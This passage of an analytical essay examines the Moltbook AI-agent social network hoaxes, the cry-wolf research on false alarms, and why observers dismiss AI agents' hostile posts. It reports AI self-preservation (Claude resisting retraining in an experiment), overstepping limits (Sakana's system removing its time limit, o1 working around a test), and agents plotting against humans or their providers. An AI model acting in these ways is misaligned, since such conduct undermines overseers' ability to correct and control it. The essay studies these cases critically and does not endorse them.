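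*Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment*, by the campaign group PauseAI, quoted Mowshowitz's warning that a person might have "instructed, inspired or engineered" any particular viral post. It also repeated his point that a future agent might copy itself to the cloud before anybody could unplug it. But it left out his guess that someone had engineered the lock-out, and described that one disputed incident as several established ones: "In some cases, AIs have already locked humans out of their accounts".

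The same statement contradicts itself on who wrote the posts. After a list of the site's top posts, which included "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", PauseAI added a clarification that AI had written them. Further down, it conceded that some posts weren't authentic, though most seemed to be. It also cited "an AI captcha" that kept humans off the site. This was probably the screenshot of a test requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second, which Newton listed among the fakes. (Moltbook did introduce a real test for agents in February.)

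Still, PauseAI drew a milder conclusion than its evidence would have supported if true. It subtitled its statement "This isn't the apocalypse but it is a step closer" and told readers that superintelligent AI had not arrived. In a comment below the statement, someone worried that people would misread PauseAI's position wrote that the event had involved "at most mundane harms" and was an illustrative example. The commenter had watched the site for hours and found it very hard to tell the agents' own posts from those that jokers and crypto scammers had prompted. The argument for a pause in AI development didn't need the lock-out story, which makes it stranger that PauseAI risked presenting it as fact.

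### Celebrities, headline writers and an AI company's co-founder

People outside the safety organizations made bigger claims, though often about how advanced or independent the agents were rather than whether they were hostile. According to the Daily Dot, Elon Musk wrote on 31 January that Moltbook showed "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian was "excited and alarmed but most excited". The claim about hostility was plainer in a post on X that Mowshowitz recorded at 20 million views. According to the post, agents were "starting to exhibit anti-human behavior" and Anthropic's headquarters "must be in full freak out mode".

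Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, showed no sign of alarm. In *Import AI 443*, an essay he was writing on 1 February, he compared Moltbook to a "wright brothers demo", an early and clumsy proof that something is possible. Most of the essay consists of questions about the future, such as what happens when agents can pay one another, hire people, or use a shared site to influence agents that arrive later. He mentioned crypto scams and didn't claim that the agents were hostile. But he overstated their independence, describing a site where agents drove the conversation "rather than people", a day after Stewart had published his findings.

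After people accused Karpathy of overhyping Moltbook, he conceded that much of the activity on the site was "garbage" and that many posts were "explicitly prompted and fake". He still maintained that nobody had ever connected so many capable agents and that the effects of such networks were hard to predict. At that point he put the number of agents at 150,000, which falls between Moltbook's own counts for 30 January and 2 February, so he must have partly corrected himself within about three days.

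Headline writers had less room for qualifications and included few. The New York Post announced that "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", as Brown recorded. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) compared the coverage to an earlier scare over two Facebook chatbots. Kahn also mocked a "normally sober science website" for the headline "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity". The website was Live Science. Its full headline continues "but some experts say it's a hoax", and its article quotes Stewart's findings. Unless Live Science added the words about a hoax later, Kahn made the headline look more alarmist by cutting it short.

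The alarm reached people outside AI research. The Washington Post, in coverage that Slashdot excerpted, described a Silicon Valley retiree who saw the apparent news on a Reddit forum about AI. On an AI art forum, someone shared the manifesto's "rot and greed" passage, calling it "seriously freaky and concerning".

### Doubters who went too far

Some of the doubters had looked for evidence of human involvement. Alexander searched X for owners who had disclosed what they told their agents, and found three, plus an agent that posted about its own prompt. Most of the four prompts amounted to "be crazy" or "go viral", and one asked for something provocative. He pointed out that four cases are very few and that people who disclose their prompts may not be typical. The Washington Post also reported that the Network Contagion Research Institute, which tracks misinformation, had traced some of the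 posts hostile to humans to human users. This finding is more directly relevant to the manifesto than Stewart's check, but it doesn't establish how many of the other hostile posts originated with the agents.

Some dismissals were as sweeping as the alarm. On 1 February an X user posted screenshots showing how he had directed his own bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity", and declared that everything on Moltbook was fake. He proved that a person could produce such a post, but not that people had produced all such posts. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a later MIT Technology Review article in which Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai said that on Moltbook "nothing happens without explicit human direction". But agents could post on their own schedule after joining, so Greyling's statement is true only if signing an agent up counts as directing every post that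 follows.

From the start, Alexander neither fully believed the alarming stories nor dismissed them. In *Best Of Moltbook*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 30 January, he described the site as "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". Three days later he called it "not too real yet" and estimated that the swarm of agents was 95% fake. He still wanted to know why models trained to be harmless would imitate "evil plotting" so readily, and whether that training would hold if they became competent enough to carry out a plot.

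### How fast the corrections came

Corrections to the private-communication story came quickly. Karpathy had probably posted by 30 January, because eudaemon_0's reply to him mentioned 33,000 agents, which matches Moltbook's counter that day. Stewart published his check on 31 January. Brown and Newton reported doubts about the screenshots on 2 February, and Field and Kahn did so on 3 February, six days after the site opened. Some of the most prominent overstatements, including Musk's and Clark's, came on the same day as Stewart's check or the day after.

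People and groups in the AI safety field responded to the stories in different ways. One of them, Stewart, corrected the story about secret communication within about a day, while celebrities and newspapers were still spreading it. Stewart could look up the accounts and see what their owners were selling. A safety campaigner popularized the lock-out story, the Center for AI Safety repeated it with a hedge, and PauseAI repeated it without one, even though two writers sympathetic to their concerns had publicly doubted it. If the lock-out happened, it was on a private computer that only Waldemar and his friend could examine, so there has been no finding on which to base a correction.

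## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

PauseAI told its readers that if anyone ever needed "a warning of the potential risks of AI, this is it". The warning included a claim about a lock-out that nobody has confirmed. A reader who believed it and later learned of the doubts might take PauseAI's next warning less seriously, even if that warning is sound.

The credibility argument generalizes from such readers. If someone publicizes weak evidence of a danger and it is discredited, the argument goes, the audience trusts the source less and discounts a later warning that deserves attention. Psychologists call this drop in response the cry-wolf effect. On Moltbook, people certainly publicized weak evidence, and some of it was discredited within days. It is less clear that this lowers trust, or that lower trust leads people to ignore a better warning. Researchers have tested both ideas,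 but mostly with warnings about tornadoes and icy roads.

### Who says AI safety has cried wolf

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, briefly argued at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in late 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". He was referring to years of general warnings and an audience that was starting to tire of them.

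In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticizes people who forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do whatever a person can, was almost here. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity, helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation, and risked "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when AGI does arrive. Marcus largely shares their goal, because he also wants society to prepare for AGI. But much of his case that they were wrong rests on a list of AI's failings from the summer of 2025. AI systems have advanced a great deal since then, so it is too early to count those forecasts as false alarms.

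Decca Muldowney, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2026) wrote *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* two weeks after Moltbook opened. Hanna and Bender are well-known critics of the AI industry's claims. The three called the agents' conversations "at best interactive fiction" and blamed Musk, Karpathy, "credulous New York Post journalists" and "industry boosters like Jack Clark". They didn't mention safety researchers. They also weren't worried that people would ignore a real danger later. The cry-wolf argument assumes that such a danger may come, and they see no sign of one in a language model that imitates Reddit.

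Some people who work on AI safety argue that false alarms from their own side make people stop listening. In an online discussion of small public incidents that might alert people to AI danger, one participant wrote that the community can make only so many alarming claims, and wanted a higher standard for the demonstrations that researchers share with outsiders.

### Whether anyone can point to a failed prediction

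Soon after Roose spoke, a defender of the AI safety movement looked for the false alarms. None of the accusations the defender collected cited a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had failed to come true. A post on X asking for examples, which fewer than 10,000 people saw, didn't produce one either.

It did find some proposals that look excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and nothing terrible had happened. The writer considered the proposal a mistake that adds to the impression of crying wolf, but not a failed prediction. People can want a precaution against something they think unlikely, just as drivers wear seat belts without expecting to crash.

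This is a fair answer to anyone who claims that safety advocates have a record of failed prophecies. It doesn't really answer Roose, who said that audiences were losing interest, because that could happen even if nobody had predicted anything specific. The search was also small, and the writer's followers on X were mostly sympathetic. Some warnings can't be proven wrong because they have no date. The writer acknowledged this in the case of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who refuses to give timelines.

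Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, questions whether people should be ashamed of a warning that doesn't come true. In *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, she points out that the boy in the fable was lying, whereas people now say "crying wolf" about anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out fine. The disasters worth warning about are often unlikely, so someone who warns honestly should expect most of them not to happen. If one failed warning is enough to disgrace someone, their first warning has to be about "the most undeniably big, bad, real wolf". Grace would rather keep detailed records of people's predictions and score them.

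Readers of Grace's essay added that a warning may look false because people acted on it and prevented the disaster. They also pointed out that the neighbors have less to lose than the shepherd, so the neighbors may reasonably stop coming while the shepherd still has good reason to shout.

Neither defense works well for the lock-out story, because PauseAI presented the lock-out as something that had already happened. Reporting a prank as a real event is wrong from the day the report appears, whereas a forecast of a 5% chance of disaster can be right even if the disaster never comes.

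### What tornado warnings show

Tornado warnings are a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect because most of them are false and somebody keeps count. The US National Weather Service issues them, and about three quarters are followed by no tornado in the warned area during the warned period. Its standard measure is

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

The ratio varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people in areas with more false alarms respond less. Most of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

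In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that similar US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in places with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. But casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard the warning, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for reasons the model didn't include.

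For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, within a month of each event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. Each additional percentage point in the ratio lowered the odds by about 2%, so ten points lowered them by about 18%, and the effect on taking shelter was larger. The researchers believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarms to protective behavior, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

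Four years later a larger study didn't find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they reported taking action.

One possible reason is that the counties were too alike. The average false alarm ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning in five years had been false. That probably isn't the whole explanation. The estimate from Trainor and colleagues implies that the odds of acting would fall by about 86% if a county went from no false alarms to only false alarms, but judging from the p-values Lim and colleagues report, their data are hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than half. The studies differed in other ways that may matter more. Trainor and colleagues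 surveyed people around the country shortly after a storm, while Lim and colleagues asked southerners to recall a past warning and included many people in mobile homes.

### Why false alarms can go unnoticed

Both surveys found that people have little idea how often the warnings are wrong. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 64.8% of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's estimates in either study once the researchers had controlled for other factors or tested the correlation directly.

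This fits poorly with the credibility argument, which assumes that people notice a false alarm and think less of the source. People might become slower to respond without consciously keeping track of false alarms, which would fit the findings of Trainor and colleagues. But Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take action. Perhaps people who take shelter at every warning are more likely to remember the false alarms.

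False alarms also did not seem to make people angry. Participants felt much more relief and gratitude after learning that a warning was false than they had during it, and about the same amount of anger and contempt. When asked how they would react afterward, 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and 44.3% said they would be more critical of them, so some must have said both. These were predictions about their own behavior, which people often get wrong.

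Ripberger and colleagues, whose 2015 study both surveys discuss, came closest to testing the whole argument. They linked false alarms to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future tornadoes. But missed tornadoes lowered trust as well. Research on volcanoes suggests something similar. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean with the eruptions of Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. People later judged the evacuation justified although no eruption followed, while the officials who failed to warn before the other two eruptions drew lasting criticism.

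People also distinguish between honest mistakes and careless ones. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm is, about two in five described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed course or weakened. Another 35.2% described a warning issued without good cause, and one respondent said "they lied to us". This distinction didn't predict who took protective action, so it may affect resentment more than safety.

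A debunked story about AI could be more damaging than a false tornado warning because the debunking can make headlines too, as it did with Moltbook. The Weather Service doesn't announce afterward that a warning was false, so most false alarms fade from memory. But the AI story could also be less damaging, because Moltbook was a single episode lasting about a week, while people in tornado country hear warnings year after year.

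### Sirens and experiments

The cry-wolf effect looks more convincing in Carnation, Washington, where a dam alarm went off repeatedly by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". A resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore." But if nobody came the first time, earlier false alarms can't fully explain why people stayed away.

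Researchers can rule out such alternatives in a laboratory by controlling how many false alarms each person gets. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads before cold nights. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. The 354 students saw temperature forecasts, and some also had a computer aid that recommended whether to salt.

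LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment has been presented as evidence both for and against the cry-wolf effect. According to the press release, students whose aid was wrong in 38 of 56 salting recommendations (68%) followed its advice less than those whose aid was wrong in 29 of 45 (64%). LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first controlled evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. In their abstract, they emphasize that lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, and Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against the effect. These accounts are compatible, since raising the false-alarm rate above an ordinary level did some harm even though lowering it slightly had no measurable benefit. A very low rate also led to worse decisions, presumably because an aid that almost never raises a false alarm also fails to recommend salting on nights when it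 would be worthwhile.

Telling the students how likely it was to freeze helped most. It did more than reducing false alarms to improve both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) looked at the same choice between a flat recommendation and a probability. Each of 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. For half of them, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75%. The loss happened in about half of all rounds, so these students did best by usually taking the risk. Some students were told the chance of a loss in each round, some got only advice on whether to pay, some got both, and some got neither.

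Firm advice worked better than probabilities when the best course was to carry on as usual. When the players needed to change course, probabilities worked better, because firm advice lost more influence after proving wrong. Giving both captured most of the benefits. In a follow-up, explaining how the advice was worked out was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

This result may not apply to AI, because the probabilities in the game were correct and the players saw within seconds how each round turned out. Nobody can tell a campaigner the true probability that an agent on Moltbook is hostile, and it may take years to learn whether a warning about AI was right. Experiments on other kinds of alarm have also produced less consistent results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether or not the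 sounds were reliable.

### The fear of looking alarmist

People who might give a warning already expect a false alarm to count against them. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on the reluctance to warn about unlikely disasters. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

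The reluctance was greater when the disaster was less likely. Another group imagined warning of a storm. Some read that it was almost certain to come and would kill a million people, and others that it had a 1% chance of coming but would kill 100 million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Those who read about the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. The researchers also surveyed 500 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The respondents worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely but moderate one, even though they were told to treat the two as equally important to prepare for.

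All of these were imagined situations, and the differences were modest. But the fear has some basis. Participants in a further study considered the same warning less justified if the disaster didn't happen, and so did judges and lawyers. People found a warner who had said how likely the disaster was more trustworthy, and less to blame when nothing happened. This agrees with the results of the salting experiment and the token game.

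### Hedged warnings against confident ones

Stating a probability may protect a warner's credibility, but some AI safety advocates don't think they should do it, as an argument among them in early 2025 shows. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had helped run an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it would be retrained to do things it had learned to refuse. In some runs, the model tried to avoid the retraining. A popular account on X, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, posted that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a model. The post left out the experiment's setup.

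Greenblatt complained that the post implied a real escape attempt outside the laboratory, and wished the account would stop doing this. One reader replied that the post had quoted Greenblatt almost word for word and that every short summary loses context. Another compared the post to drugging a man until he became violent and then reporting only that he had attacked someone. The second reply is more accurate, because the experiment tested what the model would do in a particular situation, and a reader who doesn't know the situation can't tell what the result means. Anyone who shares a hostile post without asking about the persona file risks leaving out the same kind of information.

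People who defended confident warnings had a better argument about politics. One of them wrote that hardly anyone responds urgently to a message full of qualifications, and that only technical experts would mind if a warning sounded too sure. On this view, the public and lawmakers matter more than the experts.

Kat Woods, who popularized the lock-out story, also wrote *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, in which a boy tells his village exactly how likely a wolf is. When no wolf comes, the villagers remember him as having promised one, so on the day it does come they stay in bed and it eats them. Stating the odds doesn't help the boy, but Caviola and colleagues found that it does help a warner somewhat, at least among people who had just read the figure. People who hear about a warning second-hand may never learn the odds.

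The political argument for confidence also depends on evidence that frightening messages work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on human extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report more concern when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. They compared topics, not degrees of certainty, so their study doesn't show whether a hedged extinction warning works better or worse than a confident one. But it gives campaigners a reason to doubt that making the threat sound larger and more certain will win over the public. The strongest evidence on wording, from Bolton and Katok, supports telling people plainly what to do while also telling them how uncertain the danger is.

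### Whether extinction stories crowd out other concerns

Critics also say extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

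The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. In the third, which was larger, those ratings rose slightly, but not significantly.

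*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, an official who has time for only one AI bill can't respond to everything that worries the public.

The experiments also leave the credibility argument untested, because nobody told the participants that the headlines were false. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would show people the Moltbook manifesto, then the evidence that it may have been staged, and then a well-supported warning about AI. The researchers would compare these people's reactions to the warning with those of people who had read only the warning.

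### What Moltbook did to the credibility of AI safety

There seems to be no direct evidence that Moltbook made people trust AI safety researchers less. No published poll appears to have measured this, and no prominent official appears to have cited the site as a reason to dismiss AI risk, though a passing remark would be easy to miss. Muldowney and colleagues used Moltbook to attack AI hype, but they had been attacking such hype long before the site existed.

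While the story was still fresh, George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle of agents talking was "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)". He still thought Moltbook was "worth the attention as a warning" about what could go wrong once agents manage company systems or financial transactions. The hoaxes didn't discredit the security problem for him, perhaps because the evidence for it didn't depend on them.

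Officials were dismissing AI risk before Moltbook, without a hoax to prompt them. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the reaction to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence". To attribute an official's dismissal of AI risk in the months after Moltbook to the hoax, one would have to show that the official didn't already hold that view in 2025.

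Calls to slow AI down gained support later in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

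People still listened to such warnings after Moltbook. But this doesn't refute the credibility argument, which is that false alarms leave support lower than it would otherwise have been. Nobody knows how high it would have been. AI systems became far more capable during those months, which could have raised concern more than any hoax lowered trust. The people who signed the letter work with AI every day and hardly needed screenshots to form an opinion. A voter who had fallen for the manifesto might have reacted differently. The growth in support also doesn't show that the alarm over Moltbook helped, since the same advances in AI would have raised support without it.

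### Whose trust is at stake

When the Weather Service issues a false tornado warning, people know whom to blame. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer than other people did, so a good reputation may reduce the damage. No single organization was responsible for the warnings about Moltbook, which came from anonymous accounts, celebrities, newspapers and a few safety groups. Most people who saw a frightening screenshot probably couldn't say later who had vouched for it.

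Listeners could therefore blame people who had nothing to do with the false alarm. Something like this happened with GPT-5. Altman, who was selling the model, had said it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every subject. When it fell short, Sacks and Krishnan presented this as a defeat for the people who had warned about AI. A listener who remembers only that "AI people" once panicked over a fake robot uprising could make the same mistake about Moltbook and distrust Stewart as well as the accounts he debunked.

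No study has measured how far distrust spreads this way. It may spread less among journalists and officials who follow AI closely, because they can tell a safety institute from a cryptocurrency promoter. Several reporters who covered Moltbook quoted Stewart as the person who had checked the screenshots, which could have raised his institute's standing with them.

PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety are in a different position because they published the lock-out story themselves. The Center tells its newsletter readers that they need no technical background, so many of them rely on it to check its stories. If Waldemar admits to a prank, those readers will have good reason to ask what else the Center published without checking.

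## What is lost when people learn to ignore what AI systems say

A reader who feels fooled by Moltbook may stop trusting the campaigners who repeated its stories, and may also conclude that nothing an AI system writes about its intentions deserves attention. In early 2026 people gave five main reasons for this view: a person had prompted the posts, the agents were role-playing, the models were echoing science fiction, it had all happened before, or somebody had faked it.

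Each of these reasons for dismissing a post was true of some posts on Moltbook, and probably of most of the famous ones. But a reason that applies equally well to a joke and to a sincere plan can't help anyone tell them apart.

### Fakes and prompts leave records

"It was faked" is a claim about a particular event, so evidence can prove it wrong by showing that the post was on the site and that the agent's software, not a person, sent it. Outsiders may not be able to find this out, and Platformer pointed out that it can be impossible to tell whether a bot or a human wrote any one post. But Moltbook's server records and the agent owner's computer would settle many cases. People can safely ignore a post that turns out to be fake, because it reveals nothing about any model, but one fake doesn't show that unchecked posts are fake too.

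Anyone who can read the persona file and the owner's messages to the agent can also check whether a person prompted a hostile post. From outside, the timing of posts gives a weaker clue, which Li relied on. But a prompt only explains where an idea came from, not what the model would refuse to do. According to *When Agents Talk*, harmful activity on Moltbook doesn't necessarily reflect an agent's own intent, but an agent whose model lacks adequate guardrails can carry out harmful instructions at scale. A prompted threat can therefore be poor evidence that the model is hostile and still a good reason to disconnect the agent, because a willing agent makes an owner who wants to harass somebody more dangerous.

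A post can also be false even if no one prompted the agent to write it. Mowshowitz's round-up quotes an owner whose agent posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place. Nobody seems to have asked the agent to make this up. The owner guessed that about 90% of the anecdotes on the site weren't real.

### Explanations that fit every statement

The claim that a hostile message is "only role-play" is harder to test. Alexander discussed a theory, associated with janus, that everything a language model does is a kind of pretense. On this theory, when ChatGPT answers a question about pasta, it is playing a helpful assistant well enough to give the user a working recipe. If the theory is right, an agent's promise to send an invoice is as much role-play as its threat. Nobody would ignore the invoice for that reason, so the label alone doesn't justify ignoring the threat.

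Alexander suggested looking at causes and effects outside the forum. Suppose an agent posts that it hates working on its owner's cryptocurrency site. One can check whether the project is full of bugs. One can also offer the agent a choice the next day between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop. If it is more likely to choose the shop, the complaint was informative, whether or not the agent feels anything. He compared this to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he gathers a horde and pillages the local bank, at which point it hardly matters that he began by pretending.

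"Role-play" can be a useful explanation if it comes with a prediction, for example that the hostility will disappear when the owner deletes the persona file, or that the agent will never act on it. Most of the people who used the word to dismiss the manifesto made no such prediction.

The manifesto's phrases probably did come from science fiction. But a model learns all its phrases from its training text, including those it uses to apologize or explain a tax form, and a hostile model announcing its hostility would draw on the same text. Since hostile and harmless models are about equally likely to use borrowed phrases, the borrowing is little evidence either way.

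Earlier cases are reassuring only if they resemble the new one and whatever made them harmless still applies. Kahn recalled the panic of 2017, when Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other and newspapers reported that the bots had invented a secret language. The bots had drifted into repetitive, broken English because nothing in their training rewarded them for writing properly. The episode shows that journalists can overreact to this kind of story, but it is little help in judging the Moltbook posts, in which agents proposed a private language in ordinary English. And if earlier chatbots did no damage because they couldn't do much, their record becomes less reassuring as chatbots improve.

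Mowshowitz called several of these dismissals "bad takes". He accepted that some of the famous examples would prove fake, and that the few people who had watched AI systems talk to each other for years had already seen most of this behavior. But he argued that almost all the examples closely resembled things people had observed elsewhere, so exposing one as fake didn't disprove the general phenomenon. He also valued the experiment because nobody had tried one so large and chaotic before.

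He is right that a fake can resemble something real. But when it does, the real cases are the evidence, as with the lock-out story. The fake only gives a skeptical listener something to debunk.

### How alarming behavior becomes ordinary

Alexander worried about this kind of dismissal before Moltbook existed. His September 2024 Astral Codex Ten post, *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, considers two incidents that sound like scenes from a film. In the first, the Japanese startup Sakana had built a system that writes scientific papers on its own. When its developers gave it a time limit, it edited its own code to remove the limit. In the second, OpenAI asked a new model, o1, to break into a protected file as a test. The testers had set up the computer wrongly, which put the file out of reach, but the model got around the mistake and reached the file.

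Both cases have ordinary explanations. Jimmy Koppel, a programmer who looked into the Sakana case, pointed out that the system's coding tool gives errors to a language model to fix. The error was that the program had run out of time, so the model removed the time limit. o1 was doing what its testers had asked, on a badly configured machine. OpenAI called its behavior benign but said it showed elements of power seeking, because the model had acquired extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

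Alexander described what happens when such explanations accumulate. He wrote that people in 2010 would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to users, did things its creators didn't want, edited its own code to gain power or tried to hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done versions of all of these, and each time there was a good reason not to worry. He concluded that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to escape from their computers and treats this as one more problem for the cybersecurity department.

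He complained that a series of reasonable dismissals makes it hard to draw a red line anywhere. It is reasonable, for example, not to fear a chatbot just because it invents references.

A dull explanation isn't always reassuring, though. Koppel's account explains why Sakana's system removed its time limit, but it also implies that the system would try to remove any other restriction it met as an error message. Someone who stops at "it was only fixing an error" could miss this implication, which would help them decide what to let the system run.

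### Whether pretend plotting could become real

In his February essay on Moltbook, Alexander judged that most of the plotting there was fake but doubted that it would stay that way. He wrote that Anthropic's best model could then finish about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. A person can write a manifesto for a new religion in four hours but can't build a following, and most of Moltbook's projects ended at about that stage. On one set of programming tasks, the length of task that AI systems could manage was doubling roughly every five months. Alexander expected that agents whose plans had failed for lack of memory and skill would eventually carry some of them out.

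He theorized that if the agents became more competent, "their fake evil plotting would converge to real evil plotting". Safety training is supposed to prevent this. He thought the agents might stop pretending once a plot became practical, and say that they didn't really want to rob the bank. Or being told that they were lobsters on a social network might be so unlike anything in their training that the training would stop working.

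Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI, took up this question and wondered why so few others had. He thought Moltbook showed that the companies' methods for alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, fail when an agent's situation changes, even in foreseeable ways. He didn't think role-play was much of an excuse, since he doubted that the companies train or test their models with a deliberate exception for role-playing evil.

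Dai contrasted Moltbook with a more cheerful assessment that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had published less than a week before the site opened. Leike described automated audits in which researchers give one model a scenario to test on another, such as an imminent shutdown that the second model can avoid only by harming people. The first model tries to make the second misbehave, and a third judges the result. Leike called this method very imperfect but the best measure available. He reported that one type of serious misbehavior had fallen to essentially zero in Anthropic's models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

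Some readers replied that people could have told their agents to play villains. One asked whether anyone had died, gone bankrupt or gone to prison because of Moltbook, and another suggested that the trouble might come from how the agents interacted rather than from any one agent. Someone else proposed that the nasty posts came from Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, but OpenClaw had only just added direct support for Grok, so it probably ran few of the agents.

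The reply about villains is the most damaging to Dai's argument, which depends on a safety-trained model having written hostile posts without being told to. Nobody outside knows which models wrote the famous posts or what their persona files said. Role-play is also something like an exception in practice, because most chatbots will write a villain's speech for a novelist. But a novelist's chatbot can't do much to act on the speech, while an agent on Moltbook might have had its owner's passwords.

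Leike and Dai could both be right, since the audits measured what models did in a test and the Moltbook posts showed, at most, what they would write on a forum. Researchers could connect the two by giving the same models a lobster persona, some tools and an opportunity to do harm, then seeing whether they do any. Someone who has already dismissed the posts as role-play has no reason to run that experiment.

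### The strike planned for 1 March

One of the plots on Moltbook had a date, which makes it easier to check than the manifesto. An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a 24-hour strike against the companies that supply the agents' models, provisionally set for 1 March 2026. Agents would switch to open-source models, which anyone can run without paying those companies. When Alexander wrote about the plan on 2 February, two other agents had offered to join, and eudaemon_0 was watching without committing itself.

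Alexander said in advance that a strike, "even a small one", would move him toward counting Moltbook as real in an interesting sense. He doubted one would happen, because he couldn't see how agents that struggled with tasks longer than four hours could organize something a month ahead. Remembering the date would probably have been easy, since an OpenClaw agent can schedule itself a reminder. Recruiting other agents and changing models without an owner's help would have been harder.

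There seems to be no good evidence that the strike happened. No owner seems to have reported an agent changing models that day, and no AI company seems to have reported losing customers. *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, an article by lambpetros about Meta's purchase of the site, lists among the agents' achievements that they had founded religions, launched a darknet market and "staged a labor strike", but the last item could easily be the February plan retold as an event.

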